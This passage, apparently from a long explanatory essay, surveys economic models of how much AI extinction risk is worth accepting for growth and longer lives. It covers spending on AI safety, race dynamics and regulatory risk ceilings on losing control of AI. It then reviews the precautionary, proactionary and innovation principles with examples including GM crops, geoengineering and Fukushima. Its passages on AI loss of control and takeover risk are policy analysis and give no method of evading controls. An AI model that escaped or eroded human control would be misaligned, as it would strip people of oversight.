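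e^(−dT) × u(c)

where u(c) is the wellbeing, or utility, that a person gets from consuming c, and death has a utility of zero. A little more time raises utility at the rate g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one extra unit of consumption. It also adds a risk d of losing u(c) altogether. At the best stopping point, these are equal:

g × c × u′(c) = d × u(c)

Rearranging gives

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/d

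The left side of the condition is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts this at about 6 for Americans today, because a life worth $10 million with 40 years left comes to $250,000 a year, and average consumption was about $40,000. Population and the discount rate do not appear in the condition because they scale the gains from growth and the loss from extinction equally.

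Suppose AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year (g) and carries a 1 per cent annual risk of extinction (d). Since g/d is 10, society should run the AI until people are rich enough for a year of life to be worth 10 years of consumption. With log utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, a year of life is worth 6 plus the natural logarithm of the factor by which consumption has grown. This reaches 10 when consumption has grown by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years at 10 per cent a year. The chance of surviving those 40 years is e^(−0.4), or 67 per cent, so the optimal policy in the model carries a one in three chance of extinction.

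Doubling d to 2 per cent reverses the advice. g/d falls to 5, which is less than the 6 years of consumption that a year of life is already worth, so society should not use the AI at all. Jones invented both values of d to illustrate the trade-off, and nobody can distinguish between them in practice. Anyone who quotes the one in three figure as economists' advice leaves out how much it depends on the choice of d.

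The answer is just as sensitive to risk aversion, meaning how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Log utility corresponds to a risk aversion of 1. At 2, utility has an upper limit no matter how wealthy people become. The value of a year of life then rises much faster with income and reaches 10 when consumption has grown by 57 per cent, so society should run the AI for 4.5 years and accept a 4 per cent risk. At 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, with a risk of about 2 per cent.

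People in poor countries have more to gain from extra consumption, so they might accept a gamble that rich people would refuse.

### When AI also saves lives

An AI that can raise growth to 10 per cent could probably also cure diseases. Jones therefore built a second model, in which society chooses once whether to use AI. Without AI, consumption grows at 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year, which makes life expectancy 100 years. With AI, growth is faster and mortality may be lower, but everyone might die at the start. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

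| Risk aversion | Growth of 10% a year | Growth of 10% and half the mortality | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

With log utility, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, which is one reason to prefer higher values of risk aversion. At values of 2 or 3, infinite wealth is hardly better than fast growth, because people already have most of the wellbeing that money can buy.

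Longer lives have a much larger effect because they do not lose value in the same way. At a risk aversion of 2, halving mortality raises the acceptable risk from 4.9 to 29 per cent. Putting more weight on the future makes extinction a greater loss, but it also makes AI more valuable if people could live twice as long. When Jones lowered the discount rate in the case of infinite consumption, the acceptable risk fell from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent without medical progress but rose from about 30 to 91 per cent with it.

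That last result is a reason to be cautious about the model. The model treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people, since each person faces the same odds. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree. Humanity could recover after losing a tenth of its people, and Parfit's comparison of the two nuclear wars suggests that the chance to recover matters a great deal. Jones also leaves out safety research, which might make waiting better than either using the AI now or giving it up. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include the option of a pause, but an error in the code affected the results. The corrected version, from August 2025, shows that pausing is the best choice in some cases. Models of gradual adoption, in which people learn about harms as they go, also give reasons to wait.

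### How much to spend on AI safety

Jones later assumed that companies would develop advanced AI and asked how much society should spend to make it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's output per person. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its output in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of roughly 0.3 per cent, and many experts think AI is at least as dangerous.

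How much society should spend depends on what the money can achieve. In the main version of the model, AI has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a year's output would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of output every year for a decade, or about $13,000 a year for each American. This reduces the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. The calculation counts only the interests of people now alive. If society also cared about one future generation the size of the present one, the best policy would be to spend 29.5 per cent of output.

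Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 per cent of output, and in about 65 per cent of the simulations it was at least 1 per cent. In a third, it was zero, mostly because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. In the main version, the best amount falls to zero if spending is five times less effective.

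Effectiveness is the weakest part of the estimate, because nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of safety research reduces the chance of extinction. Jones chose a range for it without deriving it from evidence. He makes a good case that a solution would be worth a lot of money, but he cannot show that anyone knows how to achieve one. His study therefore supports a rapid increase in research more strongly than an immediate commitment to spending 8 per cent of national output.

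### Later models and their critics

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find a much lower acceptable risk than in Jones's first model. They compare a world without advanced AI, growing at 1.75 per cent a year, with one in which AI takes over and either kills everyone immediately or makes growth far faster. With 30 per cent growth under AI, a discount rate of 3 per cent and a risk aversion of 1.5, the highest acceptable risk is about 0.28 per cent (misprinted in the paper as 0.0028 per cent). At a risk aversion of 2, it is about 0.001 per cent, compared with 4.9 per cent in Jones's model.

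Most of this gap seems to come from the different values placed on life. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times what they need to survive, as if someone with $47,000 a year could live on $1 a year. At a risk aversion of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, whereas Jones's figure, based on what Americans pay for safety, is 6. Growiec and Prettner's general conclusion, that even small risks justify large spending on safety, does not depend on such a high value. With log utility, where a risk as high as 45 per cent would be acceptable, they still find that people would give up at least a tenth of their consumption to avoid much smaller risks.

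Bostrom has recently argued in the other direction. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If AI far beyond human ability ended ageing and kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they might live for another 1,400 years. Launching it would raise their life expectancy as long as the risk *x* of killing everyone satisfied

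(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97 per cent. If AI added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 per cent. Discounting matters here as well. If people discount their own futures at 3 per cent a year, the 97 per cent falls to about 44 per cent.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by Bostrom, compares developing the technology to risky surgery for a fatal disease. In his fuller models, which allow for safety work, the best course is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls this kind of accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. In an online discussion of Bostrom's paper, a reader worried that people would quote the calculation to support moving faster, even though it assumed away most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that it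 covers one perspective and is not his overall view. Unlike his earlier work, the calculation leaves out the 10¹⁶ lives to come.

All these models describe what a single, well-meaning decision-maker should do, but competing companies may behave differently. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks. When the market is large enough, the firms race even though success has a negative expected value. A government could therefore agree with every number in a company's risk assessment and still have good reason to restrain the company.

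Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, avoids putting a price on catastrophe. Instead, the regulator sets a maximum monthly risk of losing control of AI, about 1 per cent in the main example, and limits the delay in development to 12 months so that a rival does not catch up. The company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then resumes development. Using rough judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Gan finds that this could cut the total risk from 75 to 8 per cent, while reducing the value customers would get from AI services over five years by 13 per cent. The approach works only if safety research is productive enough, which nobody knows.

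The regulator still has to decide whether the remaining risk is worth taking. If permanent loss of control is as bad as extinction, an 8 per cent risk is not worth taking in Jones's second model at a risk aversion of 2, even for infinite consumption. It would be worth taking if AI also halved the death rate.

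## The precautionary principle and its versions for catastrophe

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that permit or require protective action before harm is scientifically certain. It is meant for cases where regulators lack even the rough probability they would need to set a ceiling on risk or weigh expected losses against benefits.

Much of the precautionary principle's appeal comes from past mistakes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. Regulators disregarded the danger while there was no proof that asbestos caused lung disease, and by the time scientists had proof, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. German environmental policy adopted an early form of the principle in the mid-1970s, the United Nations followed in 1982, and the European Union later wrote it into its treaty.

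### The parts of the principle

Most versions of the precautionary principle combine four parts: a threat of harm, a level of evidence, a required response and a burden of proof. The two best-known texts differ on all four. Governments adopted the Rio Declaration at a UN conference in 1992. About 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists wrote the Wingspread Statement at a meeting in Wisconsin in 1998.

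| Part | Rio Declaration (weak form) | Wingspread Statement (strong form) |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Any threat of harm to the environment or human health |
| Evidence | May fall short of full scientific certainty | Some causes and effects may not be fully established |
| Response | Do not use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures | Take precautionary measures |
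| Burden of proof | Not mentioned | On whoever proposes the activity |

Suppose a laboratory wants to make an influenza virus more transmissible, and virologists disagree about whether the modified virus could start a pandemic. A government that applied the Rio wording to health could not use the disagreement as an excuse to postpone cost-effective inspections, but it could still decide against them for another reason. Under the Wingspread wording, the government should act, and the laboratory has to make the case that its work is safe.

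How strict this rule is depends on what the laboratory has to show. It is an ordinary safety standard if the laboratory only has to show that its air filters work, but a ban if it has to prove that no pandemic could ever result. The Wingspread Statement also calls for an open and democratic process that examines every alternative, including doing nothing. Critics of the strong form tend to leave out this requirement.

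The legal scholar Richard Stewart sorts versions of the precautionary principle mainly by the response each requires. In the mildest, uncertainty does not rule out regulation. Stricter versions require a margin of safety or the best available technology, and the strictest prohibits an activity unless its supporters can show that it poses no appreciable risk. Delegates to a 1990s conference on Europe's seas took one of the strictest positions, declaring that if the worst case is serious enough, "even a small amount of doubt" about safety should stop the activity.

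### Sunstein's objection

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) accepts the weak form. He calls it a truism, but a useful one, because some people do demand certainty before acting. In a 1998 survey, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until everyone was sure it was a problem.

Sunstein criticizes the strong form, which he takes to require regulation whenever there is a possible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that it gives no guidance. Regulation creates risks too, so the strong form, taken literally, forbids both regulating and not regulating. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. Manufacturers that give up asbestos may switch to substitutes that also cause cancer. A government that demands long trials for new medicines protects patients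 from bad drugs but also keeps good ones from them.

Arsenic is a good example because officials had some numbers. The US government considered cutting the limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. Estimates of the lives this would save ranged from about five to more than 100 a year. But the head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the cost would force some local water companies to close, and that their customers would then dig wells in places where natural arsenic could reach 700 parts per billion.

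Sunstein thinks people overlook these trade-offs for psychological reasons. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, they notice dangers that come easily to mind, and many assume nature is benign. Each country is therefore cautious about some things and relaxed about others. When he wrote, Europeans were stricter about hormones in beef and Americans were stricter about mad cow disease.

### Consistency and proportionality

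In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel uses the name "dilemma objection" for the claim that weak versions of the principle are trivial and strong ones are incoherent. He thinks several popular replies to it fail. One is to require a minimum level of evidence before the principle applies, but this doesn't help when the evidence for the precaution's side effects also meets that minimum. Another, from Per Sandin, is to judge a precaution only against the danger it is aimed at. Giving antibiotics to surgical patients then counts as precautionary because it prevents infection, and the spread of resistant bacteria is considered separately. Steel answers that nobody deciding how to prescribe antibiotics has a good reason to ignore resistance.

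His own solution is to require consistency. Officials first choose a version of the principle by deciding how bad the harm has to be and how much evidence they need. They may then take a precaution only if that same version would not also forbid it. Among the precautions that pass, they should prefer the cheaper ones.

For example, officials might decide to act against any credible route to a pandemic that kills millions. Experiments that make influenza more transmissible would qualify. A ban on all virus research would stop those experiments, but it fails the same test, because it would also stop work on new vaccines, and that is itself a credible route to such a pandemic. Screening synthetic DNA orders costs money and delays some experiments, but it is hard to see how it could kill millions, so it passes. A narrow ban on the influenza experiments is harder to judge, because their supporters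 say that they help with vaccines and surveillance.

Whether a precaution is consistent with the precautionary principle depends on how serious a harm must be to trigger the principle. If any threat to health were enough, the principle might rule out even DNA screening, because delaying one good drug could lead to deaths. Requiring consistency works best when officials reserve the principle for very large harms, because few precautions could cause harms that large.

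Proportionality is the related idea that a precaution should match the size of the risk. In 2000 the European Commission issued guidance along these lines, which also asked officials to examine the costs and benefits of both action and inaction. Sunstein finds the guidance generally sensible. He suggests that weak evidence should lead to more research, somewhat stronger evidence to public disclosure and still stronger evidence to controls. Beckstead and Ord's test of scientific plausibility needed a scale like this. But even a mild precaution can have serious side effects, so Steel thinks proportionality answers the charge of incoherence only with a more exact definition, which he tries to give using the idea of consistency.

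### Choosing the least bad worst case

Several philosophers have turned precaution into a rule called maximin, under which the decision-maker picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule doesn't require probabilities. Stephen Gardiner, who defended a limited form of it in 2006, imagines a choice between two gambles. In the first you either receive $100 or get shot. In the second you receive either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second gamble looks better.

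As a general rule, maximin is much too cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an option worth either 7 or 6 with one worth either 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, which gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner therefore borrows some conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls and adds one about realism. He would use maximin only when

- nobody has reliable probabilities;
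- the decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the options it rejects could have unacceptable outcomes; and
- the outcomes are realistic.

The realism condition stops people from demanding precautions against catastrophes they have invented. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that Henry Shue calls it the "anti-paranoia requirement". The condition creates a puzzle, because anyone who can dismiss an outcome as unrealistic must know something about its probability.

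Gardiner thinks climate change meets his conditions, because the cost of stabilising emissions is large but manageable. Sunstein disagrees. He expects deep cuts to raise energy prices and push people into poverty, so he thinks governments cannot be indifferent to what they would give up. Steel worries instead that the conditions make the choice so easy that many other rules would give the same answer, so they help little with harder cases.

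Maximin and minimax regret can recommend opposite actions, as an example from Sven Ove Hansson shows. Adding a chemical to a lake that may be dying might save it, might be unnecessary or might fail, and in every case it would harm animals that drink the water. Hansson gives the death of the lake a value of −12 and the harm to animals −5. Maximin chooses the option with the least bad worst case. The worst case is −17 with the chemical, because the lake could die anyway, and −12 without it, so maximin favours leaving the lake alone. Minimax regret compares how far each option could fall short of the best choice available, and chooses the option with the smallest maximum shortfall. Adding the chemical could fall short by 5, if it is unnecessary or fails, and leaving the lake alone could fall short by 7, if the chemical would have saved it. Minimax regret therefore favours the chemical. Philosophers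 have defended each rule as the right interpretation of precaution.

### Sunstein's versions for catastrophe

After rejecting the strong form, Sunstein proposed a narrower one in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006). He argued that when catastrophe is possible, it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case, for three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. Under Knightian uncertainty, nobody can calculate an expected value. The first two reasons correct for human failings and would apply even if everyone knew the odds, so only the third gives any support to maximin.

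In a later essay, *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) defends maximin, within limits. Some economists had objected that only people with infinite risk aversion would follow it. Sunstein replies that this objection assumes people can assign probabilities to the outcomes. Milton Friedman thought we could treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Sunstein responds that his two Labradors also act as if they had judged the odds of being hurt by a car or a stranger, but this does not mean that the odds are known.

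He gives more weight to the objection that complete ignorance is rare. Officials can often say that a risk is above 1 per cent and below 5 per cent, and they have little need for maximin when the range is that narrow. When they really are ignorant, he wants them to ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and what they would lose by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology might bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million. Following maximin, officials would ban it, which makes no sense for a country that can easily absorb the loss. A ban becomes more attractive as the worst case gets worse and the benefits shrink.

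Cost also matters because a society might face many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with terrible but not catastrophic hazards that it knows are likely. If it followed maximin, it could spend everything on preventing one of these catastrophes and have nothing left for a terrible hazard with a 90 per cent chance of happening.

### The ruin argument

Nassim Taleb, who writes about rare and extreme events, thinks critics like Sunstein miss the difference between harm and ruin. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, define ruin as a loss from which recovery is impossible, as when a gambler loses everything and cannot keep betting. They would restrict the precautionary principle to ruin on a global scale and use ordinary cost-benefit analysis for most other risks.

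Taleb and colleagues base their main argument on repetition. If each trial has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing ruin, a single trial looks reasonable. But by the formula Beckstead and Ord used for natural extinction, the chance of surviving 1,000 trials is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and the chance of surviving 5,000 is below 1 per cent. Anyone who accepts the first gamble because the risk is small has the same reason to accept the next one. Taleb and colleagues conclude that society must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

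This is a good warning against approving dangerous experiments one at a time, but it assumes that every trial carries the same risk. If people learned enough from each trial to halve the risk of the next, the total risk would stay below about 0.2 per cent, however many trials they ran. It also matters whether anyone plans to repeat the experiment.

Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite and no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. This argument has the same problem that Nordhaus found in Weitzman's theorem. Every option carries some chance of ruin because asteroids and supervolcanoes exist, so every option would have an infinite expected loss and nobody could rank them. A more usable rule would be to choose the option with the lowest total chance of ruin, but officials would again need probabilities to apply it.

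Taleb and colleagues judge whether ruin is possible by asking whether the harm can spread worldwide and whether its distribution has a fat tail, so that one event could outweigh all the others combined. Traffic accidents meet neither condition, because one driver's death does not cause a million others. Taleb and colleagues think small amounts of nuclear power are acceptable because the damage from an accident would be local.

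### Do genetically modified crops carry a risk of ruin?

Taleb and colleagues place genetically modified (GM) crops in the most dangerous category. In 2014 nearly 90 per cent of American corn was modified, so an undetected harm to health could affect many people. Modified plants can also breed with wild ones, and nobody could then separate the two. Traditional breeders make small changes, and a bad variety tends to die out locally, whereas engineers can make a large change to a crop that farmers then plant across whole continents.

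The Parrott Lab, a crop laboratory at the University of Georgia, doubts that this could end in global famine. For that to happen, a variety would have to replace the world's food supply and then succumb to a disease. But no plant species grows everywhere, and breeders have to adapt each variety to the local temperature, soil and day length. Few if any plant diseases occur everywhere either. The laboratory adds that if such a crop were possible, conventional breeders could produce it too.

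The biologist Trevor Charles made a similar point about monoculture, the planting of a single crop over large areas, which farmers practise with or without genetic modification. In *Response to review by Trevor Charles re: Precautionary Principle*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) agreed that monoculture is a separate danger and said that more diverse farming should replace it. They also cited a 2004 report in which the US National Academy of Sciences ranked methods of changing crops by their likelihood of unintended genetic effects. The riskiest method was mutation breeding, which uses radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, and the next three were forms of genetic engineering. Taleb and colleagues doubted that the ranking would be the same for ecological effects.

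The mathematics alone does not show that GM crops threaten ruin. The formula shows what happens if each new crop carries a fixed chance of ruin, but whether it does is a biological question. Taleb and colleagues reply that nobody needs a carpenter to calculate the odds at roulette. That is true once we know how many slots the wheel has, but biologists dispute whether any of the slots means ruin. Taleb and colleagues are right that a few decades without disaster cannot prove safety, and that people can't wait for evidence of an extinction before acting. But they still need a plausible way for GM crops to cause ruin, and the mechanisms they describe could cause serious regional or health problems without coming close to ending humanity.

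The Genetic Literacy Project's *Nassim Taleb’s Precautionary Principle nonsense and warped “GMO” pseudo-category* (2015) attacks the idea that "GMO" names a real class of organisms, which fits Walport and Craig's advice to ask which gene is in which organism. *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014), a blog post, calls Taleb's argument mathematically rigorous but too absolute and biologically naive. The step about infinite harm seems less rigorous than the post suggests.

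The argument works better for engineered pathogens. A virus that spreads between people already has a way to reach the whole world, and an experiment repeated in many laboratories resembles the series of gambles in the formula.

### Trading one risk for another

All these rules have problems when the precaution is also dangerous. Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, has studied such cases, which he calls risk-risk trade-offs, since the 1990s. Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, blames much of the neglect of side effects on how governments work. An agency usually has one mission and limited legal powers, and the people who suffer the side effects may have no voice in its decisions.

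Wiener and John Graham recommend that officials identify and compare all the important effects of a policy, then look for a "risk-superior move" that reduces several risks at once. For example, airbags were saving adults but killing some children. Seating children in the back and designing airbags that adjusted to the passenger could protect both groups. Officials can't trace every side effect, so Wiener suggests investigating those where better information is most likely to be worth the cost and delay.

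He thinks the case for precaution is strongest for existential risks, where trial and error fails. But the precautions might cause a different catastrophe, and officials have to assess that risk too.

### Stratospheric geoengineering

Geoengineering is probably the clearest example of a choice between catastrophes. Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made five points about it in a case study for Beckstead and Ord's 2014 chapter. Putting sulphate particles in the stratosphere could bring large benefits, but with a small, hard-to-assess risk of catastrophic side effects. The particles would affect the whole planet, which puts "all our eggs in one basket". People might be unable to stop adding them without causing sudden warming. A single nation, or even a wealthy individual, could in principle start adding them. Once the technology exists, doing nothing is also a choice with long-term consequences.

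The Rio version gives little guidance here. Uncertainty about warming is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against it, which might include particles, but the same reasoning applies to controls on particles, whose side effects are also uncertain.

The Wingspread version puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to inject the particles. In practice this amounts to a ban, because the effects are global and nobody could fully test the method without exposing everyone to it. But the same burden should fall on companies that emit greenhouse gases. If governments enforced it only against geoengineering, they would block a possible remedy without restricting the emissions that cause the problem.

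Steel's consistency requirement, under which a rule cannot reject a measure it also recommends, gives a more useful answer. A rule that calls for action against any credible global catastrophe would support injecting particles to stop extreme warming, then reject them because an interruption could be catastrophic. A permanent ban could fail in the same way if extreme warming were likely without the particles. Cutting emissions would pass, unless the cuts were severe enough to threaten a catastrophe of their own. An international agreement on who may use the technology would also pass.

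Maximin selects the option whose worst case is least bad. If an interruption would be more destructive than ordinary warming, as Baum suspects, maximin favours refusing the particles, just as it favoured leaving Hansson's lake alone. Minimax regret might favour using them if refusing could turn out to be the worse mistake. Gardiner's conditions do not clearly hold, because people would care greatly about escaping severe warming. Sunstein's catastrophic harm principle supports precautions against both disasters, and his later questions about costs would lead officials to compare the two. Officials would have good reason to refuse the particles if ordinary warming looked bearable, but the possible benefits would count for more if warming threatened to be as bad as an interruption.

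Taleb and colleagues would almost certainly reject the particles. They oppose adding a new intervention to prevent harm, because its indirect effects may create the risks it is meant to avoid, and they prefer to remove the cause. This is a strong argument for cutting emissions early, but it is less helpful to people already living with dangerous warming, because cutting emissions does not remove the carbon dioxide already in the air.

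None of these rules would stop a country that decided to act alone. A government facing famine at home could use maximin to justify starting the injections, because its own worst case would result from doing nothing. In Wiener's terms, cutting emissions early is the risk-superior option, because it reduces both warming and the temptation to act alone.

### Precaution and artificial intelligence

Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh note that refusing geoengineering is at least feasible and may be the default, but commercial pressure makes some other dangerous technologies, most obviously AI, much harder to hold back.

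Sunstein uses AI to test the case for maximin. He sees no good basis for deciding whether the chance of horrific harm within the next 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent, and the good record of earlier inventions does not provide one. Gardiner's condition that the probabilities are unknown may therefore hold. The condition that decision-makers care little for the gains is not met, because eliminating the worst case would also mean losing what Sunstein calls "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety.

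He still concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. If we take too many precautions, he writes, "well, so be it". That attitude fits badly with his warnings about cost. It is easy to accept for safety tests and secure storage of AI models, but much harder for a ban that might delay cures for common diseases.

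Anyone who shares Friedman's view of probability would reject the starting point, since a government that permits or bans AI is already acting as if it had judged the odds. A milder criticism is that officials are not completely ignorant of the odds. The AI experts in the forecasting tournament gave widely varying estimates, but officials can test policies across that range without resorting to maximin. Narayanan and Kapoor's test, which a policy must pass even if the risk is negligible, would rule out most costly precautions.

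Sunstein's argument can also support building AI. He says that when two options have equally bad worst cases, people should choose the one with a far better best case. This reasoning would apply if humanity were likely to destroy itself without AI, as in Baum's hypothetical example. So the dispute is partly about how dangerous the world would be without AI.

Steel's requirement helps in deciding whether to pause AI development. A pause that covered every serious developer might meet it, though it would delay any benefits. If only the careful developers paused and a reckless rival overtook them, the pause itself could credibly lead to catastrophe. Gan's model limits the delay to 12 months for that reason. Safety tests before release would have the same problem only if they slowed careful developers enough for a rival to catch up.

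## Letting innovation proceed by default

Strong versions of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to use a new technology. Some writers would instead put it on anyone who wants to restrict one. They accept that new technologies do harm, but they think people mostly become safer by trying things and learning from their mistakes, which people can't do if a government prevents those mistakes.

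### Safety through trial and error

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing a harm, with resilience, the ability to recover from harms that nobody predicted. Wildavsky and Wildavsky explain in *Risk and Safety* that officials who rely on anticipation have to know what the harm will be, how likely it is and how to prevent it without making things worse. They rarely know all of this. Resilience depends on resources that help in almost any emergency, such as money, knowledge and good communications.

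Greater wealth can therefore make people safer. Wildavsky and Wildavsky cite an estimate that a 15 per cent rise in income reduces a 45-year-old factory worker's risks as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. A safety rule that makes people poorer could cause deaths even if it works as intended.

In his review *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, the sociologist James Short (1990) writes that Wildavsky favoured anticipation only when people could predict a change well and knew what to do about it. Wildavsky argued that a system stays stable because its parts take risks and some of them fail. Restaurants, for example, get better partly because bad ones close. But Short points out that backups protect a system only if their failures are independent. When a laboratory releases a pandemic virus, the damage spreads far beyond the laboratory, unlike when a restaurant closes.

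Wildavsky had made an exception for such cases ten years earlier, when Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that people need to anticipate dangers when "the slightest error could ramify throughout the system to cause catastrophe". This exception is hard to reconcile with his later test. Officials can seldom predict what a new technology will do and seldom have a proven remedy, so the test usually favours resilience, even where one error might leave nobody able to recover.

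Short also doubts Wildavsky's reading of history. Wildavsky reasoned that because society keeps getting safer even as new hazards appear, the benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. But many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists discovered only recently, often because governments were monitoring public health. Some of the improvement that Wildavsky credits to trial and error came from anticipation.

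### What a restriction has to overcome

The philosopher Max More turned a similar outlook into a set of rules, which grew out of a 2004 meeting of the Extropy Institute, a group that promoted using technology to extend human abilities. Under *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), officials may consider a restriction only if an activity's possible harm has both "significant probability and severity". They must count the benefits that would be lost, allow for people's ability to adapt, keep the restriction proportionate and set a date to review it.

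Much depends on what counts as a significant probability. A 1 in 10,000 chance of human extinction amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, but an official could dismiss the risk by calling that probability insignificant. More's order of priorities does not settle the matter. It puts irreversible harms ahead of temporary ones, which raises the priority of extinction from a future technology, but it also puts immediate and well-established threats ahead of distant and uncertain ones, which lowers it.

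Adam Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation* (2016) gives a more detailed test. Thierer, then at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre in Virginia, would let people use new technologies by default and deal with problems as they arise. He would require anyone who wants to restrict a technology in advance to make a compelling case that it will do serious harm, supported by a strict comparison of benefits and costs. He says this is not an absolute rule, and that governments rightly restrict uranium and bazookas. He writes that precaution might make sense when a harm has the five features in the table, which applies them to the three recurring cases.

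| Thierer's test | Engineered pandemic virus | Interrupted geoengineering | Loss of control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly probable | No, on most estimates | Unknown | Disputed |
| Tangible | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it leads to physical harm |
| Immediate | Only once somebody has made the virus | Only once the world depends on the particles | Disputed |
| Irreversible | Probably, once it spreads widely | If civilisation collapses for good | Possibly |
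| Catastrophic | Yes | Possibly | Possibly |

None of the three clearly meets every condition. Thierer leaves probability out of the list of conditions in his main text, and that looser version would justify some precautions against a virus that already exists. Requiring an immediate threat is still a problem, because it may be too late to control a danger once it is immediate. He seems to recognize this difficulty, since he finds the argument for prudence easier to make for human cloning and genetic experiments.

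### The European innovation principle

In Europe, a lobby group called the European Risk Forum proposed the equivalent idea, an "innovation principle", in 2013. Whenever policymakers considered new legislation, they would assess and address its effect on innovation. *The Innovation Principle* (Leonard, 2016) supports the proposal and presents it as a way to recognise society's need for innovation as well as precaution.

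*Innovation principle trap* (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2018) uses freedom of information requests to trace how the innovation principle spread. In 2014 the Forum, whose members included chemical, oil and tobacco companies, sent the president of the European Commission a letter signed by 22 chief executives. When the principle first appeared in a Commission document the next year, the footnote cited only a paper by three business lobbies. National ministers endorsed the principle in 2016, adding a footnote that recalled the precautionary principle. The Forum's chair replied that tobacco companies had played no part in launching or promoting the idea, but Corporate Europe Observatory found one of them listed at a 2017 meeting about it with Commission officials.

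A joint declaration published by Prescrire (2019), a French medical journal, called the principle incompatible with precaution. Whether it is depends on how officials use it. They can study a pesticide rule's effect on innovation and still adopt the rule. But under the principle they are also supposed to "address" the effect, and a company could read this as a promise to weaken the rule. The idea's origins are a reason to watch for this, but they don't show that it is wrong to count lost innovation against a rule.

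The European Commission's *Ensuring EU legislation supports innovation* describes the principle as a requirement to consider innovation at each stage of lawmaking, while upholding Europe's standards. The principle sets no threshold that a restriction has to meet, so it is much weaker than More's or Thierer's rules. Officials have also applied it unevenly. Renda, Dell'Aquila and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of the State of Play of the Innovation Principle*, found that only 40 of 219 impact assessments from 2020 to 2025 (18 per cent) explicitly assessed effects on research and innovation, down from 35 per cent in 2017 and 2018. The principle still has no clear legal basis or agreed definition.

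### What caution has cost

The best-known recent evidence that caution can cause deaths comes from Japan, which shut down all its nuclear power within 14 months of the 2011 Fukushima accident and imported more fossil fuel. In a Cato Institute brief, the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimate how many people died because electricity became more expensive.

The economists compared regions that had depended on nuclear power to different degrees. Prices rose by around 10 per cent in regions that had used almost none and by up to about 40 per cent in those that had used a lot. Because the government regulated household prices closely, the economists could treat the increases as a result of the shutdown rather than of changes in demand. People used less electricity within a month or two of each rise, especially in winter. The economists found that cold weather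 killed more people when electricity cost more. They estimated that the higher prices caused at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in Japan's 21 largest cities, which hold 28 per cent of its people.

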